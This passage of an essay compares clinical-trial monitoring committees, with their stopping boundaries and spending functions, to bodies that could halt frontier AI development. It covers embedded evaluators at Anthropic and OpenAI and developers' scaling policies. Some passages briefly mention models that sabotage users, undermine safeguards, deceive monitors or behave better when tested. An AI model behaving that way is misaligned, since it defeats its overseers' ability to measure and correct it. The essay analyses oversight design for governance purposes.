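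A developer could also blind part of its own staff. For trials in which the sponsor's medical staff can see who takes which treatment, the FDA suggests a barrier that keeps the comparative results from the people who propose changes to the trial. An AI company could similarly keep the questions used in its final safety tests from the team that trains the model. But the trainers and the testers would still report to the same chief executive, who wants the model to pass. The FDA warns that outsiders can always question whether a sponsor's own statisticians are separate enough from their colleagues, and the same doubt would apply here.

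A halting body's internal discussions should also be confidential, because members may speak more freely if the developer can't find out who argued for a stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also protect the developer's staff in this way. Under their proposal, an outside supervisor reads the full record of each major decision and the public reads a summary. The supervisor doesn't disclose who challenged the decision, so that a junior employee can object without being punished.

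The concern about share trading in medical trials applies to AI with little change. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is preparing to go public. An evaluator who knew that an Anthropic model had failed a safety test would have information that investors could profit from, so evaluators should be barred from trading shares in the companies they assess.

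### What the embedded evaluators may see and publish

In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators much deeper access, and OpenAI followed. This led to a new role, the embedded evaluator, in which an outside assessor works inside the developer with access comparable to an employee's. In practice the access varies widely.

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish some safety information because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, but evaluators can examine it and publish their conclusions. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero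 (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require the removal of certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' unedited written reasoning. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can publish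 what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developer's safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice models doing so. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR will study misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's.

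Conversations with staff are a weak point. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Even so, an employee with a serious concern can't raise it with Apollo in private, and the most worried employees may be the least likely to speak if the company will know.

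Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The restriction protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also lets the company decide whether Apollo can publish facts that only OpenAI employees know.

OpenAI's redaction terms have some useful limits. The company may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report and can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. But it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will learn least about the models that Apollo considers most urgent to examine.

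OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A short delay is sensible when a report describes an unfixed security flaw, since publishing at once would help attackers. But a halting body needs the right to recommend a stop immediately, even if the public report comes months later.

Transluce will give its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and can also take disputes there. The committee can therefore compare the public report with the full one, which is a safeguard against excessive redaction. But three of the committee's four members sat on OpenAI's board, according to the last public account of its membership, so the full report may never reach anyone outside OpenAI's governance.

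### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's first major report based on high access examined how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faster research gives a halting body less time to check each model before the next one arrives. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, finishing on 29 October 2026. The team took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal test results, computing power, staffing and surveys. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

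METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main measure, an index combining scores on many tests, had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate. But other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR tentatively estimated that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

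Readers could see these figures but not most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed this material to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, though some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it.

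The redactions matter more because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. A reader might reasonably rely on a trusted expert's summary of clear evidence, but another expert might reach a different conclusion from this evidence, and no outside expert could check it.

Outside assessments of AI developers can avoid heavy redaction. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies removed nothing important to the conclusions of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, apart from the redactions disclosed in the report. The later study was about the speed of research, where the evidence is closer to a developer's most valuable secrets.

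An evaluator with private access can also catch a company's mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but thought the report didn't provide enough evidence to show this. METR published both its original review and a version updated for Anthropic's expected corrections, so anyone can see what the company had got wrong before it revised its report.

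The public version of Anthropic's next risk report left out some of the uncertainty in the confidential version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The public version, published in August, described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. The confidential version gave a central estimate just below two but added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Without access to the confidential version, METR could not have shown the public how close the figure was.

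### How much the public should know

The LIGHT trial strongly supports keeping early medical results secret, because publishing the Contrave figures ruined a measurement that was still under way, and waiting would have produced a better one. That reasoning doesn't apply to METR's findings, since METR's estimate would have been just as accurate if evidence about the speed of Anthropic's research had been published.

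Anthropic's reason for secrecy is different and deserves some weight. If the redacted material would help competitors develop AI faster, publishing it could increase the danger that METR was investigating. But the material is also commercially valuable, so the company would want to hide it even if it posed no danger. Readers who see only the redaction can't tell which reason mattered more.

The main argument for disclosure is that the people whom an AI catastrophe would harm, and their representatives, need enough evidence to judge whether the developers should be allowed to continue. A committee of the British House of Commons tried to get such evidence from Anthropic. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to the company on 27 November 2026 about the redactions in METR's report. On 4 December Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee either the full report or the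 missing information. White (2026) accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

The FDA can get access to a DMC's records after a trial, but Parliament had no comparable access. A committee of politicians may be the wrong body to trust with trade secrets, but a public authority with technical staff and a legal duty of confidentiality could read the full report and tell Parliament whether the evidence supported it. In the letter, White mentions Anthropic's work with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, but does not offer to show the institute the report.

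Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a rule under which the developer may withhold the content of a record but must disclose that the record exists and give a reason and a period for each omission. Under this rule, a description of a new training method in METR's report might stay secret for two years, because a competitor could copy the method. It would be harder to justify an equally long period for a figure showing how much faster research was going, since a competitor could learn little from it about how to achieve the same speed. The evaluator, or a public authority that had read the full report, should settle disputes about the period, because the developer has a reason to keep extending it.

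## Writing the stopping criteria in advance

Trial planners write down what would justify stopping a trial before anyone sees the data. This guards against two problems that a DMC's independence and secrecy don't prevent. Chance can make a useless drug look effective for months, and members who hope for a result can see a promising difference between the treatment groups and decide it is large enough to stop.

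### Why repeated looks mislead

Researchers usually judge a gap between two groups by its p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the drug did nothing. By convention, they call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. A trial of a useless drug therefore has a 5 percent chance of a false positive if they test the data only once, at the end.

Suppose the committee instead looks five times, at equal intervals, and stops the first time the p-value falls below 0.05. Peter Armitage and two other statisticians showed in 1969 that this raises the chance of a false positive to about 14 percent. With ten looks it is 19 percent, and with twenty it is 25 percent. The gap between the groups drifts up and down as results arrive, and each look is another chance to catch it when it happens to be large. Five separate trials would give a 23 percent chance of at least one false positive.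 The chance is lower for five looks at one trial because each look includes all the data from earlier looks.

An AI developer can make the same mistake by testing successive versions of a model and releasing the first that passes. Suppose an unsafe version has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests five such versions, each on fresh questions, the chance that at least one passes is 23 percent.

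### Three stopping boundaries

The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look, so that the chances of error over the whole trial add up to about 5 percent. A stopping boundary specifies how strong the evidence must be. Statisticians developed three well-known versions in the 1970s:

- Stuart Pocock's boundary uses the same strict threshold at every look.
- The Haybittle-Peto boundary, named after John Haybittle and Richard Peto, uses a very strict threshold at every interim look and the ordinary one at the end.
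- The O'Brien-Fleming boundary, named after Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, is almost impossible to cross at first and becomes easier as data accumulate.

For five equally spaced looks, the p-value must fall below these figures:

| Share of data collected | Pocock | Haybittle-Peto | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 40% | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| 60% | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
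| 80% | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 100% | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.041 |

Pocock's boundary gives the best chance of an early stop, but it makes the final test stricter. A drug that finishes with a p-value of 0.03 fails, although it would have passed if nobody had looked early. The other two boundaries leave the final test almost unchanged. Haybittle-Peto lets the total false-positive rate go slightly over 5 percent, by at most 0.4 of a percentage point with four early looks at 0.001.

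The trial of two HIV drugs shows why the choice of boundary matters. At its first review, the gap had a p-value of about 0.009. That would have crossed Pocock's boundary with five looks, giving the committee grounds to stop the trial over a difference that disappeared within a year. It would not have crossed either of the other boundaries.

### The spending function

These boundaries assume that planners know how many looks there will be and when. Real committees meet when their members are free, and sometimes call an extra meeting because of a scare. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed fixing something else in advance: how much of the permitted error the committee may have used by any point in the trial. They measured progress by the information fraction, t, which in a trial that counts heart attacks is the number so far divided by the number planned. Their best-known spending function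 behaves much like the O'Brien-Fleming boundary:

α\*(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z_{α/2} / √t)

Here α is the total permitted chance of a false positive. Φ(x) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve falls below x, and z_{α/2} is the value that such a number exceeds with probability α/2. The function is close to zero early in the trial and reaches α at the end.

Suppose a trial's planners accept a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly finding a benefit (a one-sided α of 0.025, half the usual 5 percent because it covers errors in only one direction). They schedule one interim analysis, when half the planned statistical information is available.

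1. The value that the bell curve exceeds with probability 0.0125 is 2.241.
2. Dividing it by √0.5, or 0.707, gives 3.170.
3. The probability of exceeding 3.170 is 0.00076. Doubling it gives 0.0015, which is the error the committee may spend at this look.
4. The bell curve exceeds 2.96 with probability 0.0015, so 2.96 is the critical value.

The committee should therefore consider stopping if the drug is ahead by at least 2.96 standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of a gap due to chance. At the end of the trial, the threshold is 1.97 standard errors, compared with 1.96 if there had been no early look.

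In a trial planned to run until 400 heart attacks, the halfway look comes after 200. If the drug does nothing, each heart attack is equally likely to fall in either group, and the standard error of the difference between the groups is √200, or about 14. At this look, the drug group must have at least 42 fewer heart attacks than the placebo group, or 79 against 121. At the end it must have at least 40 fewer, or 180 against 220. The required difference is nearly the same at both looks, but it is 21% of all heart attacks at the halfway point and 10% at the end.

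The LIGHT trial's early result was much weaker than this kind of rule requires. After a quarter of the planned events, the threshold would have been about 4.3 standard errors. The split of 35 to 59 events that Orexigen publicized was only about 2.5 standard errors.

The spending function lets a committee add or move an interim look at the data. But the calculation assumes that the timing of looks doesn't depend on the results, so members should not schedule an extra look when they see that the results are close to the stopping boundary.

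### Stopping for futility

The FDA includes futility among the interim findings that might ethically require an early end to a trial. Statisticians measure futility by conditional power, the probability that the trial will end with a significant result given the data so far. That probability depends on what the committee assumes about the rest of the trial.

Suppose the planners of the 400-event trial hoped that the drug would prevent 28 percent of heart attacks, which would give the trial a 90 percent chance of success. Halfway through, there have been 96 heart attacks in the drug group and 104 in the placebo group. To finish with 40 fewer heart attacks than the placebo group, the drug group must have 32 fewer among the remaining 200. If the drug works as well as the planners hoped, the chance of that is slightly better than even. The chance is about 5 percent if the present trend continues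 and about 1 percent if the drug does nothing.

A committee could defend either continuing or stopping on these figures, so the charter should state in advance which assumption about the drug's effect it will use. The effect the planners originally hoped for is a cautious choice, because there is little reason to continue a trial that looks hopeless even on that assumption. In this example, conditional power on that assumption would fall below 10 percent only if the drug group had about 12 more heart attacks than the comparison group.

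### Less proof for harm than for benefit

A committee accepts weaker evidence of harm than of benefit mainly because wrongly finding a benefit does more damage. Doctors may then give a useless drug to patients for years, and may consider it unethical to run the trial that would expose the error. The main loss from wrongly finding harm is one candidate drug. Participants also accepted the drug's risks in the hope of a benefit, so once a benefit looks unlikely, the committee doesn't have to prove that the drug is dangerous before advising against giving it to more people.

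A charter could therefore set a critical value of 1.96 for harm and 2.96 for benefit at the halfway look. The committee would consider stopping for harm if the drug group had 28 more heart attacks than the placebo group (114 against 86), but would need to see 42 fewer to consider stopping for benefit. The lower threshold for harm causes more false alarms, since a harmless drug has about a 2.5 percent chance of crossing it at that look.

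When doctors already use the treatment widely, a committee may wait for clearer evidence before stopping a trial for harm, because weak evidence might not convince them to stop prescribing it.

The same reasoning can set a threshold for halting AI work. Suppose a delay would cost $1 billion and the accident it might prevent would cost $1 trillion. On expected cost alone, the delay is worthwhile if it removes more than a one-in-1,000 chance of the accident. At these costs, requiring 95 percent confidence that the model is dangerous before halting would be far too strict. Both figures are invented, and real ones would be disputed, but a halting body's decisions will depend on some view of the two costs even if it never writes that view down.

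### Why a boundary does not bind the committee

Statisticians write a stopping boundary for one outcome, but the committee is responsible for the whole trial. After the results cross the boundary, members may reasonably wait for the next interim analysis if some hospitals have not yet reported their latest deaths, if the drug prevents heart attacks but causes serious bleeding, or if another trial has just found the opposite result. They may also recommend stopping when the results have crossed no boundary, because planners cannot foresee every danger.

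If a committee stops a trial for benefit before the drug reaches the boundary, a false positive becomes more likely and the 2.5 percent limit no longer holds. Continuing after the drug has crossed the boundary is safer, because the drug still has to pass at the end, which makes a false positive less likely.

Letting AI work continue after the evidence reaches the stopping threshold is more dangerous than halting it early, and a developer under commercial pressure will usually be able to think of a reason to continue. The rules could therefore leave the oversight body free to halt work early, but require it to publish its reasons if it lets work continue past the threshold.

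### Do trials stopped for benefit exaggerate it?

In the 400-event trial, the committee can stop for benefit at the halfway look only if the drug appears to prevent at least 35 percent of heart attacks. If the drug really prevents 20 percent, every trial that stops for benefit at that look will overstate the effect. These lucky results make the news, though they occur in only about 9 percent of trials of a drug that effective.

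Dirk Bassler and colleagues measured the problem in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (2010). They compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that had not, covering the same 63 questions. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the completed trials of a drug found that it prevented 20 percent of deaths, a stopped trial would typically have reported 43 percent. The largest discrepancies came from stopped trials with fewer than 500 events. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials taken together showed no significant benefit.

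Several statisticians, including Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes, replied that the comparison exaggerates the bias. Trials with a lucky first half tend to stop early, so those that run to the end include too many with an unlucky first half and tend to understate the benefit. The difference between the two groups therefore combines an overstatement in one with an understatement in the other. Boris Freidlin and Edward Korn had also calculated in 2009 that the overstatement is small in well-designed trials that stop after collecting at least half of the planned information.

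The critics have a good case against the size of Bassler's estimate, but they don't dispute that a small trial stopped early because of a striking result probably overstates the effect. AI developers should expect a similar bias if they end safety testing as soon as the results look good.

### An error budget is not a risk allowance

Statisticians say that a committee "spends" its α, and a halting body would similarly use up a risk allowance over time. But a risk allowance limits the chance of harm, while the spending function limits the chance of a wrong conclusion. In the example above, the committee spends 0.15 percentage points of its α at the halfway look, whether the drug has killed nobody or 50 people.

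In a trial, each look at the data uses up some of the error budget but harms no one. Running an AI model uses up its risk allowance whether or not anyone looks at the data, so a halting body has good reason to look often. Each trial also starts with a new error budget, while all the developers covered by a risk allowance share it. If the allowance is one in 10,000 for a year, ten launches that each carry a risk of one in 100,000 use it up.

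Statisticians can keep a trial's risk of a false positive within a set limit because they know how much the treatment and control groups will differ by chance when a drug does nothing. They have no such theory for the probability that an AI model will cause a catastrophe, so any amount counted toward a limit on that risk is an estimate.

An error rate can still be part of that estimate. Suppose one new model in 1,000 has a hidden tendency to sabotage its users, a safety test misses 5 percent of such models, and a model that the test misses has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe. Each release carries a risk of 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.1, or five in a million, and 20 releases would use up the year's allowance. A developer that reports only that its test catches 95 percent of dangerous models has supplied one of the three numbers needed for the estimate.

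### What a clean record can show

A DMC can compare treated patients with a control group, but nobody can compare this world with one that has no frontier AI. For frequent failures, such as misleading a user, a developer can use an old model as the control by running it and the new model on the same tasks. This doesn't work for a catastrophe, which the developer must prevent from happening even once.

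The remaining evidence is a run of tests without a disaster. If the chance of disaster in each test is p, the chance of n independent tests without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n. After 300 clean tests, for example, a risk above one in 100 per test is implausible, because a model that dangerous would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing them all.

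| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the risk per test | Chance of a clean record if the true risk is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 99.97% |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 37% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 5% |

Showing that a risk is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. A thousand such tests provide almost no evidence that the risk is that low, since a model with a risk of one in 10,000, a hundred times too high, would still pass all of them about 90 percent of the time. Being unable to rule out a higher risk doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because a perfectly safe model would produce the same results.

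Even three million tests might not be enough, because the formula assumes that they are independent and resemble real use. If a developer runs 3,000 scenarios 1,000 times each, and the danger depends on the scenario, those runs are equivalent to 3,000 tests and the bound is one in 1,000. The bound is meaningless if the model recognizes tests and behaves better during them. It also matters whether the limit is per task or per year. A model that carries out ten million tasks a day, with a one-in-a-million risk on each, would cause about ten disasters a day. If the limit is one in a million per year, a developer would need evidence equivalent to three million years of operation without a catastrophe.

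### Criteria based on precursors

Halting criteria therefore have to be based on precursors, which are more common than a catastrophe and would normally come before it. The three main kinds are capabilities, incidents and failed safeguards. A capability is something the model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. An incident is something it has already done, such as breaking into another company's systems. A safeguard fails when, for example, a monitor misses an agent deleting its own records.

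Precursors need far fewer tests. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to attempt something dangerous, a monitor to miss it and a second barrier to fail. If 300 clean tests of each step put its risk below one in 100, multiplying the three gives a combined risk below one in a million from only 900 tests. But the multiplication is valid only if each step was tested under the conditions that the earlier failures would create. A model clever enough to deceive the monitor may get past the second barrier by the same method. If those two always fail together, the combined limit rises to one in 10,000. A halting body should therefore treat the failure of one safeguard as evidence about the others, and have them retested before work continues.

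The criteria also need a review schedule. The FDA warns that a short trial may finish before its committee can make a difference, and suggests pausing so that members can review the results before the next group of patients enrols. A long training run could include similar pauses. In 2024 Anthropic adopted a schedule that required a full assessment whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements. The interval had previously been three months, and Anthropic (2026) records on its policy page that it once missed the deadline by three days.

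### What developers' policies say about halting

Twelve developers had published policies on severe AI risks by December 2025. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the policies included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. Those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft included both, and only Cohere's included neither.

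OpenAI would not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it had sufficiently reduced the risks, and it also required safeguards during development for a "Critical" capability. Meta pledged to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk.

Most of these thresholds are less precise than a stopping boundary. One of OpenAI's thresholds for biological weapons is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, meaning help beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide. Two competent testers could disagree about whether some help was meaningful, but not about whether 79 is at least 42 less than 121. Microsoft defended its qualitative thresholds by saying that the science of assessing these risks is young and needs flexibility. That is a fair reason for not inventing a number, but qualitative thresholds leave the developer to interpret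 its own criteria when it has the most to lose from a strict reading.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly addresses this problem by requiring signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing their thresholds and to comply with it.

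### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pausing if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

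In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the tests behind that commitment, which had been specified in advance, with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had reached one threshold, on automated AI research, was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

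Two weeks later the company removed the commitment to pause. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) it explained that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that had paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Two commitments to delay remain, and both depend on competitors:

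- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay work until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

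Neither covers what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors have weak protections. The company's argument is strong in that situation, since pausing alone might achieve little. A drug company doesn't face this problem, because the FDA can stop its rivals' trials on the same grounds. But if the company may end its delay when a competitor catches up, the length of the delay depends on the race, and the model may be just as dangerous when work resumes.

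Opinions differ on how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by a staff member defending the change, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. These views can both be right, because people may rely on a commitment even when its author can revise it. Anthropic changed this one before it had ever forced a pause over this threshold.

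### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

The threshold on automated research matters because AI that speeds up its own development could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. In February, Anthropic defined this threshold as the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In April, it clarified that "progress" meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers.

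Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated AI research. Either models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. The baseline is the rate the company would expect without much help from AI, or the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help, whichever is higher. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if models normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year, they would have to improve by a factor of 9 × 9, or 81.

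Anthropic thus reworded the definition twice in the months before it had to apply it. It described the April change as a clarification, and a more exact definition is an improvement. But a trial's planners settle their definitions before anyone knows the results, whereas Anthropic was watching its own rate of progress while it revised its own.

Events moved quickly in the autumn, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). When Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued from METR's published assessment, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that the threshold had already been met. Anthropic said on 9 November that it didn't think its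 newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it announced in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress.

Letting an expectation count is sensible because measurements of progress lag behind the research that produced it, so waiting for proof could mean acting months late. A DMC makes a similar forecast, also based on assumptions about the future, when it calculates conditional power. But its formula and assumptions can be written into the charter, where the FDA can check them. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and that METR could not publish the company's forecasts.

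Meeting the threshold does not alone require a halt. At that point, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and search the logs for threats, and test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies. It also plans to get better at finding holes in its own safeguards and to report on all of this work, subject to outside review. The company had already launched the security projects by April, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it met its goal of matching outside bug hunters at defeating its protections against chemical and biological misuse.

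A determination based on future models also leaves it unclear when some of the policy's other rules apply. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. If only future models cross it, a report on current models might not need that review. The commitment to delay when Anthropic is ahead also covers models that the company will imminently develop, but it still requires clear evidence about competitors.

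Three weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Eadicicco (2026) reported the pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, drawing on an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic's policy leaves it free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and the company had written that it would strongly consider pausing even where no commitment applied. In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a worrying model.

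Pausing general release is also an imperfect response to this threshold, because staff can still use the model to speed up research. A criterion for AI-accelerated research would need to trigger a limit on internal use or on new training runs.

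## Recommending a stop, and what the sponsor may do with it

After a trial crosses a stopping boundary, the committee still has to agree on a recommendation, the sponsor has to accept it, and doctors at perhaps hundreds of hospitals have to tell their patients to stop taking the drug. The sponsor is free to refuse, and may have a lot of money at stake.

### From the closed session to the sponsor

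Members work out their recommendation in the closed session, often without a vote. Thomas Fleming, a statistician with long experience of these committees, told a public meeting held by the FDA (2001) that he generally objected strongly to votes and thought members should discuss a problem until they agreed. Unanimous advice is also harder to dismiss, because a sponsor that learns of a four-to-three split can side with the minority and still claim expert support.

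Members of a monitoring board don't always agree on whether to stop a trial. In December 2003, the board monitoring the Women's Health Initiative's trial of oestrogen pills in older women was divided. The pills had increased strokes, and some members wanted to end the treatment while others preferred to continue and warn the participants. The US National Institutes of Health, which sponsored the trial, made the decision itself and stopped the pills in early 2004. In a commercial trial, a split like this would leave the decision to the sponsoring company, which has the most to lose.

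The committee can also recommend changes milder than ending the trial. If serious bleeding occurs mostly in patients over 75, for example, it can recommend excluding them. The FDA also mentions lower doses, screening tests to identify people at particular risk, and a new consent form describing the danger, which current participants may also have to sign. An AI halting body would need similar options, such as cutting off an agent's internet access while ordinary use of the model continues.

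A pause can give a sponsor time to resolve a doubt. In 1993 the biotechnology company Centocor was testing an antibody, HA-1A, against septic shock when an interim analysis suggested that the drug was increasing deaths. The result met the trial's stopping rules for both harm and futility, and the trial ended the next day. Centocor also suspended enrolment in a second trial, in children with a related infection, and asked the FDA to review the data. FDA staff preferred to stay blinded and suggested that the monitoring committee examine the results of both trials instead. The committee recommended continuing the children's trial, which was still running two years later.

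The FDA advises committees to deliver a recommendation in writing and also in conversation, where the sponsor can ask questions. The committee should include few figures, if any, and the sponsor can restrict them to a small group of staff until it has decided how to respond. The written version should explain the committee's reasons in a form that the sponsor can forward to ethics boards and the FDA.

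The sponsor then decides whether to follow the recommendation, but it has legal duties whatever it thinks of the advice. It must report serious and unexpected harm to the FDA and to all the trial's investigators, who generally inform their ethics boards. US regulations allow 15 days from when the sponsor determines that the finding qualifies, so a sponsor that takes longer to decide also delays the deadline. If the sponsor determines that its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk, it must end the trials concerned within five working days. The FDA also wants sponsors to report safety recommendations about milder side effects, although the regulations don't require this.

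### The arrhythmia trial

In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats. Survivors who had these beats were more likely to die, so suppressing the beats seemed certain to help. Regulators had approved two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, for serious arrhythmias (abnormal heart rhythms), but no trial had shown that such drugs prevented deaths. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in June 1987 to find out whether they did. The institute planned to enrol 4,400 people and compare encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine, with placebos.

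The investigators had designed the trial to test only for benefit. According to DeMets and Friedman's *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the monitoring board added a boundary for harm that was as strict as the one for benefit, with a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm over the whole trial. The board called it advisory because members didn't want to wait for the results to cross it before recommending a stop.

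By September 1988, about 1,150 people had joined the main trial, and 19 had died suddenly in one group and 3 in the other. The board had chosen to see the groups only as X and Y. Because it had expected several hundred deaths by the end of the trial and had seen only 22 in total, it decided not to ask which group was taking the drugs and to meet again in six months. The gap was wide enough to cross the boundary for harm, but some deaths had not yet reached the database. The complete counts for that date, 22 and 10, would not have crossed it. If the board had recommended a stop in September, its evidence would have weakened as soon as staff checked it. But members who knew that the 19 deaths were among patients taking the drugs might still have wanted to look again sooner.

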